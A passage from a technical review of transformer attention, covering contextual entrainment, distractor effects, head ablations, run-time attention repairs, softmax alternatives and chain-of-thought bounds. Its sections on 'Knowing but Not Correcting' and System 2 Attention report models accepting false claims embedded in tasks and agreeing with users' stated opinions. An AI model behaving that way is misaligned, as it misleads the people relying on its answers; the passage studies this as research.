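In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, all four types made the measured token more probable. These tokens usually started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the added text could multiply it by 10 to 100. The effect of a random word is the most informative, because its meaning could not make it a better answer. Meaning still affects the size of the increase, as false statements raised the probability more than true ones.

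Extra text could also help. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's main language was added before the prompt, the model favoured "Spanish".

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave every head in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch and trained the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is strictly on or off, so they used a smooth, partly random approximation during training. The switches minimised

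$$\ell(\text{distracting token}) - \ell(\text{correct token}) + \lambda \times (\text{share of heads switched off})$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the list of heads short. For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 of the 1,024 heads. The table shows their effect on questions that played no part in the search.

| | Lead of correct token over distracting token (logits) | Average rank of distracting token |
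|---|---|---|
| All heads on, question alone | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| All heads on, distracting text added | 7.69 | 38 |
| 36 heads off, question alone | 11.62 | 1,707 |
| 36 heads off, distracting text added | 13.20 | 1,290 |

The added text cut the odds of the correct token against the distracting one by a factor of about 22. Switching off a small group of heads removed most of that effect, so those heads cause most of the entrainment. Accuracy on translation, spelling correction and similar tasks fell by at most about 3 percent when they were off.

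However, the correct token kept an average rank of 1 in all four conditions. On these questions, entrainment raised the wrong answer's probability but didn't make the model give it. The heads also do more than respond to the distractor. Turning them off gave the correct token a larger lead than it had with the heads on and no distracting text. This is unsurprising because the search rewarded anything that widened the lead.

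Entrainment doesn't fit either diagnosis neatly, because the models answered from facts learned in training and the prompt held no evidence for the heads to miss. But the experiment does show an effect that could outweigh evidence the heads have found, particularly when the right answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

### Whole sentences and shared heads

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whether the effect extends to full sentences and whether it changes models' answers. In one example, "Paris is part of France" comes before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" They measured how much more probable the statement became as a reply. They found entrainment across 26 models from seven families, with questions about both facts and opinions. It mostly weakened as models grew, except with false statements.

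They also searched six models for the responsible heads, separately for each of 16 relations, such as the one between a city and its country. They counted a head as shared if it turned up in at least half of these searches, and shared heads made up 2 to 4 percent of each model's heads. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Heads switched off | Rise in log probability per token | Accuracy on the question alone | Accuracy after a statement |
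|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Heads found for that relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

With all attention heads on, the statement made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as probable, and one true but irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points. The drop varied greatly between models. Accuracy fell from 61.5 to 7.8 percent for the untuned version of Gemma-2-9B, while the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B did not get worse.

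Switching off the heads found for each relation removed almost all the entrainment, but raised accuracy after a statement by only 1.4 points. Switching off the shared heads raised it by 3.8. Either most of the lost accuracy has another cause, or removing the heads did enough harm to hide the benefit. The third column partly supports the second explanation, because switching off the relation's own heads lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on questions without any added text. Some untuned models may also have treated the statement as an example of what to write next.

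Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to each relation, because their searches returned different sets for different relations. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this by finding heads with one relation and switching them off for another. They used prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" for 19 relations in four families, including parts of objects and types of animal. Each set contained 80 heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Their recovery score divides the increase in the correct answer's lead by the amount the distractor had reduced it, so 1 means full recovery.

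| How the researchers chose the 80 heads | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Search over all relations together | 1.46 |
| Search on the relation being tested | 1.40 |
| Search over the relation's family | 1.31 |
| Search over the family, without the heads from the first row | 0.96 |
| Heads that searches on single relations rarely picked | 0.08 |

Searching for heads on all relations together worked as well as searching on the tested relation alone. Of the 80 heads the combined search found, 75 also appeared in at least one search on a single relation. Heads found on a different relation worked best when that relation was in the same family as the tested one. Zheng and Shi conclude that relations share a core set of heads, and that the effect of further heads depends on the relation. The shared set also interfered less with ordinary questions.

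In Liu and Chu's results, by contrast, removing shared heads eliminated only about half of the entrainment. Differences in method could explain this. Zheng and Shi searched for shared heads directly and fixed the size of every set, while Liu and Chu kept the heads that their separate searches had in common. Zheng and Shi also scored recovery only where the distractor had done measurable harm, which was about three quarters of their examples. Recovery scores above 1 indicate that removing these heads does more than cancel a distractor, which is also a problem with Niu and colleagues' results.

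### More attention on distractors when answers are wrong

The most direct recent support for misplaced attention is *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which added distracting text to 11 tests of reasoning models. Text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0, while random documents cut it only to 70.8. The more closely the distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the worse they did.

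For the attention analysis, Lee and colleagues used simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant figures added. For example, a question about how many animals you have might include the probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. They measured how much attention Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave to the added text while writing its response. The model gave that text far more attention when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

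This is a correlation in one small model, on one kind of problem. Attention to the distractor could have caused the errors, but a model that is already using the cat's weight in its calculation will keep attending to that figure. Problems with more tempting distractors may also be harder for other reasons. More attention to the distractor doesn't necessarily mean less to the evidence, since the extra attention could come from sinks or other words. Liu's filler experiment measured attention to the evidence itself, but its results were also correlational.

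### Attention on the right part of an image

The main evidence that models find the relevant content but don't use it comes from vision-language models. These split an image into patches, turn each patch into a token and let a transformer attend to those tokens together with the text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions about images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In the later layers of several models, that region got much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. In one error, the model attended to the correct region but added "nano receiver" after "logitech", probably because the words often occur together in its training text.

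Images of pages are closer to the contract example. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, turned the documents behind HotpotQA questions into images and tested four vision-language models. In roughly the second half of the layers, attention on the evidence rose well above attention on other text, and attention followed the same overall pattern across layers whether the answer was right or wrong. In two related models, evidence got somewhat less attention when the answer was wrong, as we would expect if misplaced attention contributed to the errors.

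Both comparisons are correlational, and both measure attention per token relative to an average. A region can lose much of its weight and still be well above average, as in the contract clause example. Averaging over heads could also hide a failure in the few heads that mattered.

Zeng and colleagues redrew each page with the evidence text 1.5 times as large and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions.

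| | Right with enlarged evidence | Wrong with enlarged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the plain page | 260 | 55 |
| Wrong with the plain page | 219 | 466 |

Enlarging the evidence corrected 32 percent of the wrong answers and made 17 percent of the right ones wrong, so accuracy rose from 31.5 to 47.9 percent. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had located the evidence but needed help to use it. The experiment shows that the presentation of the evidence affects accuracy, but it doesn't favour that explanation over misplaced attention. Characters 1.5 times as tall and as wide cover about 2.25 times as many patches. If each patch keeps the same weight relative to the others, the evidence as a whole gets more attention, as well as being easier to read.

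These results can't be assumed to hold for text, mainly because a vision-language model can attend to the right image patches and still misread the letters in them, whereas a text model receives tokens that are already identified. Vision-language models also tend to rely on text more than images, which Liu and colleagues suggest is one cause of the models' errors. Text models use the same attention mechanism, though, so weight on a token still doesn't guarantee that its content determines the output. Experiments on images can't show how often text models fail to use evidence they have attended to.

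### False claims that models register but do not correct

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure in text. They wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim, such as a request to summarize Einstein's Nobel speech about relativity. They presented each claim both alone and inside an ordinary task with a background, a format and an instruction not to add unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 percent of the claims presented alone but 10.0 percent of those inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0 percent and 68.3 percent, respectively.

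Chen and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3.5-9B, using 134 false claims that the model corrected when they stood alone but accepted when they were part of a task. The model's vectors at the claim were almost identical in both settings, and it assigned the claim's words similar probabilities. They conclude that the model registers the error but does not act on it. These measurements don't establish that, because the same words would probably produce similar results whether or not the model had recognised a falsehood. The better evidence is that the model corrects the claims when they stand alone, so it must have the relevant knowledge.

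When the claim was inside a task, attention to it was about 0.6 times as strong in the early layers as when the claim stood alone, and 2 to 2.3 times as strong in the late layers. The vectors that lead to correction and to compliance separate most clearly in the middle layers, so compliance may already be determined by the time attention to the claim returns. If so, the failure is partly due to misplaced attention in the layers where it matters, which an average over all layers would not show.

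The attention figures are correlational, but Chen and colleagues also intervened on the model's vectors. They added the average difference between the two settings to the running vector in a middle layer. The model then corrected 58.2 percent of the claims it had previously accepted. In a separate comparison, the learned direction led to corrections in 50 percent of cases and a random direction in 10 percent. The model therefore had the knowledge and could use it after a change in the middle layers, although its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.6 to 61.0 percent. The intervention did not directly change attention to the claim, so it doesn't show whether the early drop in attention causes the failure.

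This case of unused evidence is also unusual because the fact the model fails to use comes from its training, not from the prompt. Each task included an instruction that discouraged corrections, and some of the models may have been following it.

### Deciding a single case

None of these studies of wrong answers changed only the attention weight on the evidence, so none can show which diagnosis is right for a given error. To find out, researchers would need two matched prompts. The first would be a contract for which the model wrongly gives the landlord's notice period of 30 days. The second would be the same contract with the landlord's clause replaced by one of equal length about parking, for which the model correctly answers 90 days. Since every other word keeps its position, researchers could transfer attention weights from one run to the other.

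They would first find the heads that gave the tenant's clause the most weight in the successful run, both at the question and just before the first word of the answer. They would then make the following changes to the failed run in order, keeping each one in place, until the answer is correct.

| Change to the failed run | What a corrected answer would mean |
|---|---|
| Give those heads their attention weights from the successful run | They had been reading the wrong text |
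| Give them their complete outputs from the successful run | They had read the right clause but copied altered content from it |
| Switch off the heads that make "30" more probable | The evidence had arrived, but a copied distractor outweighed it |

If the answer is still wrong after all three changes, the fault is probably in other heads or in the feed-forward layers that process the heads' output. Making the same changes to random heads in the same layers would show whether any disturbance would change the answer.

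If the first step corrects the answer, researchers would need one more check, because giving the tenant's clause more weight also takes weight from the landlord's. They could leave the tenant's weight unchanged and move the landlord's to an attention sink. If this alone corrects the answer, the heads were already giving the tenant's clause enough weight, and the error came from the weight they gave the landlord's.

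## What attempted repairs reveal about the cause

If changing one part of a model removes its errors, that part was probably involved in them. But a repair can make up for a fault somewhere else, as glasses do for a misshapen eye. The most informative repairs change only one thing and fail when researchers make the same change in the wrong place.

### Raising the weight on the right passage

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, tested whether misplaced attention causes wrong answers. They gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents, one of which held the answer, and picked the heads that gave that document the most weight while the model was answering. For questions that the model could answer from that document alone, they compared its right and wrong answers when it had all 20. The strongest head gave the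 document 0.29 of its weight when the model answered correctly and 0.11 when it didn't.

Next they changed the attention weights directly. If a head gave the right document a total share $\pi$ of its attention, they replaced that share with $\pi^\tau$ and adjusted the head's other weights in proportion. With $\tau = 0.1$, a share of 0.11 becomes 0.80.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 20 documents | 0.590 |
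| All 20, right document strengthened in 20 heads | 0.916 |
| All 20, right document weakened in the same heads | 0.320 |
| Right document only | 0.847 |
| The 19 other documents only | 0.276 |

Strengthening attention to the document in a similar number of random heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. This is the best evidence so far that misplaced attention can cause wrong answers, because accuracy rose and fell with the attention weight and only certain heads mattered. However, the repair did more than restore normal attention. It raised the document's share of attention to 0.80, far above the 0.29 that went with correct answers, and the model did better than when it saw only the right document. The extra weight may also have pushed the model to copy from the document.

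In practice, nobody can label the right document in advance, so Zhu and colleagues trained "focus directions", fixed vectors that they added to the queries and keys of the same heads. Accuracy rose from 59.4 to 67.1 percent, a much smaller gain than with labels. The added attention came mostly from the sink, and attention to the wrong documents did not fall. Making the vectors about three times as strong reduced accuracy to 45.8 percent.

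Results on HELMET, a broad set of long-prompt tasks, were mixed. At 64,000 tokens, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on one hidden-sentence test from 48 to 63 percent but lowered the overall average of the instruction-tuned Llama model. Zhu and colleagues report that 34 of 48 task averages improved with either a positive or a negative direction. They tried four settings for each, so some would have improved by chance.

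### Using a model's own heads to choose

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, let the model's heads decide which text to strengthen. They used the heads that Zhang and colleagues had found by matching questions to evidence. Their method has three steps for every token the model writes:

1. Run the model up to its middle layers and average the attention weights of those heads.
2. Select the highest-ranked tokens until they hold at least 95 percent of that weight, up to 8,192 tokens.
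3. Add $\log \beta$ to the scores of the selected tokens in every head, which multiplies their weight by $\beta$ relative to the rest, and run the whole model.

The idea came from a task in which a model follows a path through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step dropped from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. At most steps, the chosen heads still ranked the right link in their top 5 percent, but their weight on it fell about as steeply as accuracy. So a head can rank the evidence highly and still pass on too little of it to decide the answer.

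The table gives accuracy on whole paths, in percent. "Uniform sharpening" multiplies all scores by the same factor, whatever the token.

| | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 19 | 1 |
| With uniform sharpening | 59 | 25 | 2 |
| With DySCO | 65 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 32 | 21 |
| With uniform sharpening | 82 | 40 | 19 |
| With DySCO | 79 | 46 | 33 |

The choice of tokens mattered more than sharper attention alone. At 16,000 tokens, the 8B model scored 20 when random heads chose the tokens and 23 when the selection stayed fixed throughout the answer, compared with 33 for the full method. But at 32,000 tokens the method hardly helped this model, so either the selection was too broad or something other than attention weight was causing the failure.

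With prompts of 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, and by 3.5 points on judging claims about books. It also raised the model's MRCR score by 3.5 points, but Ye and colleagues had used MRCR to set the method's strength. DySCO increases the computation for each new token by about 60 percent. Because reading the prompt takes most of the computation, the total rises by only about 4 to 6 percent for an answer of 8,000 tokens.

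### Scaling what heads pass on

A third run-time repair, SEAL, leaves the attention formula unchanged and multiplies each head's output by a learned number. Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) first removed single heads from LongChat-7B, an older open model, while it looked up numbers in a long list. Removing some heads lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and removing others raised it by as much. Weakening the harmful heads by 10 percent raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32 to 56 percent.

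They then learned the multipliers from 50 made-up examples in the format of the test. Accuracy at 31,000 tokens reached 80 percent with one multiplier per head (1,024 in all) and 88 percent with a separate multiplier for every entry in the heads' outputs. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed (42.5 before, 42.3 and 42.2 after). The gain was even larger on a task of finding the most common words in a list of 32,000 tokens, where Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.6 to 99.7 percent.

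In one error that Lee and colleagues examined, the model wrote 24856 instead of 24819. At the first wrong digit, the correct "1" already had a high score, but several heads pushed the score for "5" higher. These heads outweighed correct information the model already had, much as in the studies where switching off a few heads removed the influence of distracting words.

But one example can't show how common this is. SEAL's success also doesn't distinguish between the possible causes, since changing an early head's output changes where later heads attend. The multipliers depend on the task too, since those learned for counting words transferred to another counting task but not to variable tracking. SEAL's success does fit the view that the limit comes from training, because a model that could do almost none of a task needed only small adjustments to its existing heads.

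### Changing the softmax

If dilution causes errors in long prompts, a function that resists dilution should prevent them. One option is to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the input length, as Chiang and Cholak did. Another is to replace the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. The best-known family is $\alpha$-entmax:

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha - 1)s_i - t\big]_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

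The brackets turn any negative number into zero, and $t$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes the ordinary softmax. At $\alpha = 2$ it is called sparsemax. Suppose a head gives a score of 3 to the tenant's clause, 2 to the landlord's clause and 0 to a clause about parking.

| Function | Tenant | Landlord | Parking | Tenant, after adding 1,000 more tokens with a score of 0 |
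|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With $\alpha = 1.5$, any token scoring two or more points below the highest score gets zero weight, however many such tokens there are. Tokens within two points still share the weight, and if the two notice clauses tie, each gets half. Exact zeros can therefore prevent dilution by clearly irrelevant text but not competition from similar text.

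Experiments with log scaling support dilution as one cause. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) scaled scores by a learned multiple of the logarithm and found that models retrieved key information from long prompts better. Models trained this way from the start handled longer inputs best, but those that switched during or after training also improved. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compared two kinds of scaling in a model that combines attention with recurrent layers. Multiplying all scores by 1.5 helped the model find hidden sentences beyond its training length, but a factor that grew with the logarithm of position helped more. If sharper attention alone were enough, the constant should have helped as much.

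Position matters too. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), log scaling improved the retrieval of a hidden passkey with both rotary encoding and the paper's own position encoding, but the paper's encoding did better with and without scaling. *Scale-invariant Attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025) adjusts attention scores according to position, so that total attention and its sparsity follow the same pattern at short and long range. Models with this adjustment predicted text better on inputs longer than those in training.

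Sparse functions can do better still on artificial tasks. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) combines entmax with a learned sharpness and reports success on these tasks with inputs up to 1,000 times the training length. In language models, it reports better retrieval than scaled softmax at eight times the training length.

Large models need a form of sparse attention that avoids computing every score, because that computation takes most of the time that sparsity could save. In *DashAttention*, Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) split the text into chunks, used entmax to choose among chunk summaries, and applied an ordinary softmax within the chosen chunks. They continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on 16,000-token texts and tested it at the same length. The chunk selection skipped about 75 percent of the text.

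| Training and use | RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with ordinary attention | 85.3 | 47.7 |
| Trained and run with chunk selection | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Trained with chunk selection, run with ordinary attention | 86.7 | 48.7 |

Skipping most of the text lowered accuracy only slightly, and the model did best when it could attend to everything again. The small gain in the last row must come from training, since the model used the ordinary softmax at test time. So weight on irrelevant tokens did little harm at a length the model had trained on. The experiment doesn't test longer inputs, where dilution should matter more.

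Another proposal leaves the weights unchanged and enlarges the head's diluted output. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, studied a task in which a model must give equal probability to every token missing from its input. They proved that if a simple one-layer model gives missing tokens a lead of $C$ on inputs of one and two tokens, then under a further condition those tokens keep a lead on longer inputs, but only of $2C/s$ at length $s$. A lead of 10 guarantees only 0.2 at 100 tokens. Normalising the output of attention helped on this task and several other artificial ones. It can help only where averaging shrinks the useful signal without replacing it, so it would probably do little in the million-token study of Gollapudi and colleagues, where text from other documents had replaced most of the signal.

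Makers of some large open-weight models say they have altered attention. Meta said in 2025 that Llama 4 rescales attention at run time to handle longer inputs. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, also from 2025, add a learned constant to each head's softmax denominator, and DeepSeek built sparse attention into V3.2 to reduce the computation that long prompts require. Companies rarely publish such details about their strongest closed models, so outsiders can't tell whether a different softmax contributes to GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on long prompts.

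### Removing the distracting text

Removing irrelevant text from a prompt tests that text's effect without changing the model. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, had Llama-2-70B-chat rewrite each prompt without the irrelevant or opinionated parts, then answer from the rewritten version alone. Some prompts were factual questions with an added opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure."

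| Prompt | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| With the opinion | 62.8 |
| With the opinion and a request for an unbiased answer | 71.7 |
| Rewritten version together with the original | 74.5 |
| Rewritten version only | 80.3 |
| Original question without the opinion | 82.0 |

On arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, rewriting the prompt raised accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent. The model could evidently recognise most of the unhelpful text when asked, yet that text swayed its answers while it remained in the prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar concluded that attention has to exclude such text completely. However, training also makes chat models tend to agree with their users, so a user's opinion in the prompt could lower accuracy even if attention worked perfectly. The arithmetic problems avoid this objection, but rewriting helped less on them. All these prompts were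 short, so dilution played little part.

Later work partly supports the method. Shortlisting documents also helped in the million-token study. Du and colleagues had models recite the relevant text before solving a problem, which improved GPT-4o's performance on RULER by up to 4 percent. But a rewrite can omit information needed for the answer, and Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes copied long texts incompletely. Ye and colleagues report that strengthening selected tokens worked better than compressing the prompt or retrieving parts of it, perhaps because the remaining text stays available. The problem has persisted since the models of 2023, as text written to resemble the question also misled Gemini 2.5 Pro.

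### Writing intermediate steps

With written reasoning, a model can look up one item at a time and record each result, instead of finding and combining everything in one pass. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how many written tokens this takes. The proof starts from Hahn's result that fixing a share of the input leaves each internal vector dependent on at most $c$ symbols. For each token the model writes, the proof then fixes at most $c$ more symbols per head and layer, so that the token no longer depends on the remaining symbols. If the number of written tokens grows more slowly than the input, most symbols are still free at the end, but changing them cannot change the answer.

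In PARITY, one free symbol can change the correct answer, so the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. The same holds for finding the median of a list, computing the middle digit of a product and deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. For regular languages, hard attention needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the input's length. Recognizing brackets nested to a fixed depth needs none, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a model must write out steps to find the subject of a sentence.

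Intermediate steps that record nothing don't help much. Amiri and colleagues proved that if a model writes only dots before its answer to PARITY, the number of dots must grow faster than any polynomial. In their experiments on strings of up to 500 symbols, models succeeded when they wrote the running parity after every symbol, or after every second or third, but dots helped far less. The benefit therefore comes from the recorded results, not just from extra computing time. The bounds apply to hard attention and worst-case inputs, and it is an open question whether softmax attention could learn to manage with fewer steps.

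In a September 2026 study, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues examined how written reasoning affects retrieval in real models. They hid up to 20 short records in essays and asked models to count them. Across 12 comparisons, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, the median model's accuracy in a 1,000-token text was 100 percent with 3 records, 30 percent with 10, and zero with 20.

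When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answered directly, certain heads spread their attention over nearly all the records. When the models reasoned, they listed the records, and before each item other heads attended mainly to the next record. Switching off these heads raised the error rate on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, while switching off random heads in the same layers raised it by 10 and 7.

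The models used the written list to give the total and no longer needed the original text at that point. Erasing the internal vectors of the records in the prompt left accuracy unchanged, at 97 percent for Qwen and 70 percent for Gemma, while erasing those of the list cut it to 1 percent for Qwen and 15 percent for Gemma. With the list, the models had to search only a few lines instead of thousands of tokens.

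To check that writing out the letters makes the difference, Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch to count letters. Both had the same architecture and training budget, but only one learned to list the letters before answering. That model reached 95 percent accuracy, and its heads learned to attend to one letter at a time. The other reached 21 percent, and its heads spread their attention over many letters. What a head attends to therefore depends on what the model is trained to write.

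A model that reasons in written steps doesn't have to combine everything at once, but each lookup can still fail because of dilution or competing text. This is why strengthening the right tokens also helped models that were already reasoning. With five records, Gemma's accuracy when reasoning fell from 100 percent at 1,000 tokens to 43 percent at 20,000, not far above the 33 percent it scored without reasoning. If every lookup fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the chance of counting $N$ records correctly is about $(1-\gamma)^N$. With a failure rate of 2 percent, the chance of counting 20 records correctly is about 67 percent.

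### Building in the parse

For grammar, the corresponding repair is to give a model the parse tree instead of relying on it to learn one. Transformer Grammars, which Laurent Sartran and colleagues introduced in 2022, generate a sentence together with the brackets of its tree. When a phrase is complete, the model compresses it into a single vector, and a mask stops later words from attending to the words inside. After "The keys to the cabinet", the position that predicts "are" can't attend to "cabinet" directly and has to use the vector for the whole phrase. These models did better than ordinary transformers on tests of syntax and at predicting single sentences.

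Pushdown Layers, from Shikhar Murty and colleagues in 2023, are less strict. The model estimates how deeply each word is nested and uses the estimate to adjust its attention, so it can learn to skip completed phrases. It needed a third to a fifth as much data as an ordinary transformer to generalise grammatically, and predicted text about equally well.

Explicit structure therefore improves grammatical generalisation. Pushdown Layers help largely by reducing the data needed, which suggests that ordinary attention is limited more by how readily it learns syntax than by what it can express. But both methods need parsed text for training, and neither was tested on models near the size of today's largest, which see far more text and may have less to gain. Transformer Grammars, the stricter design, also predicted whole documents less well when they compressed every sentence into one vector, because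 later text often depends on particular words that the vector doesn't preserve.
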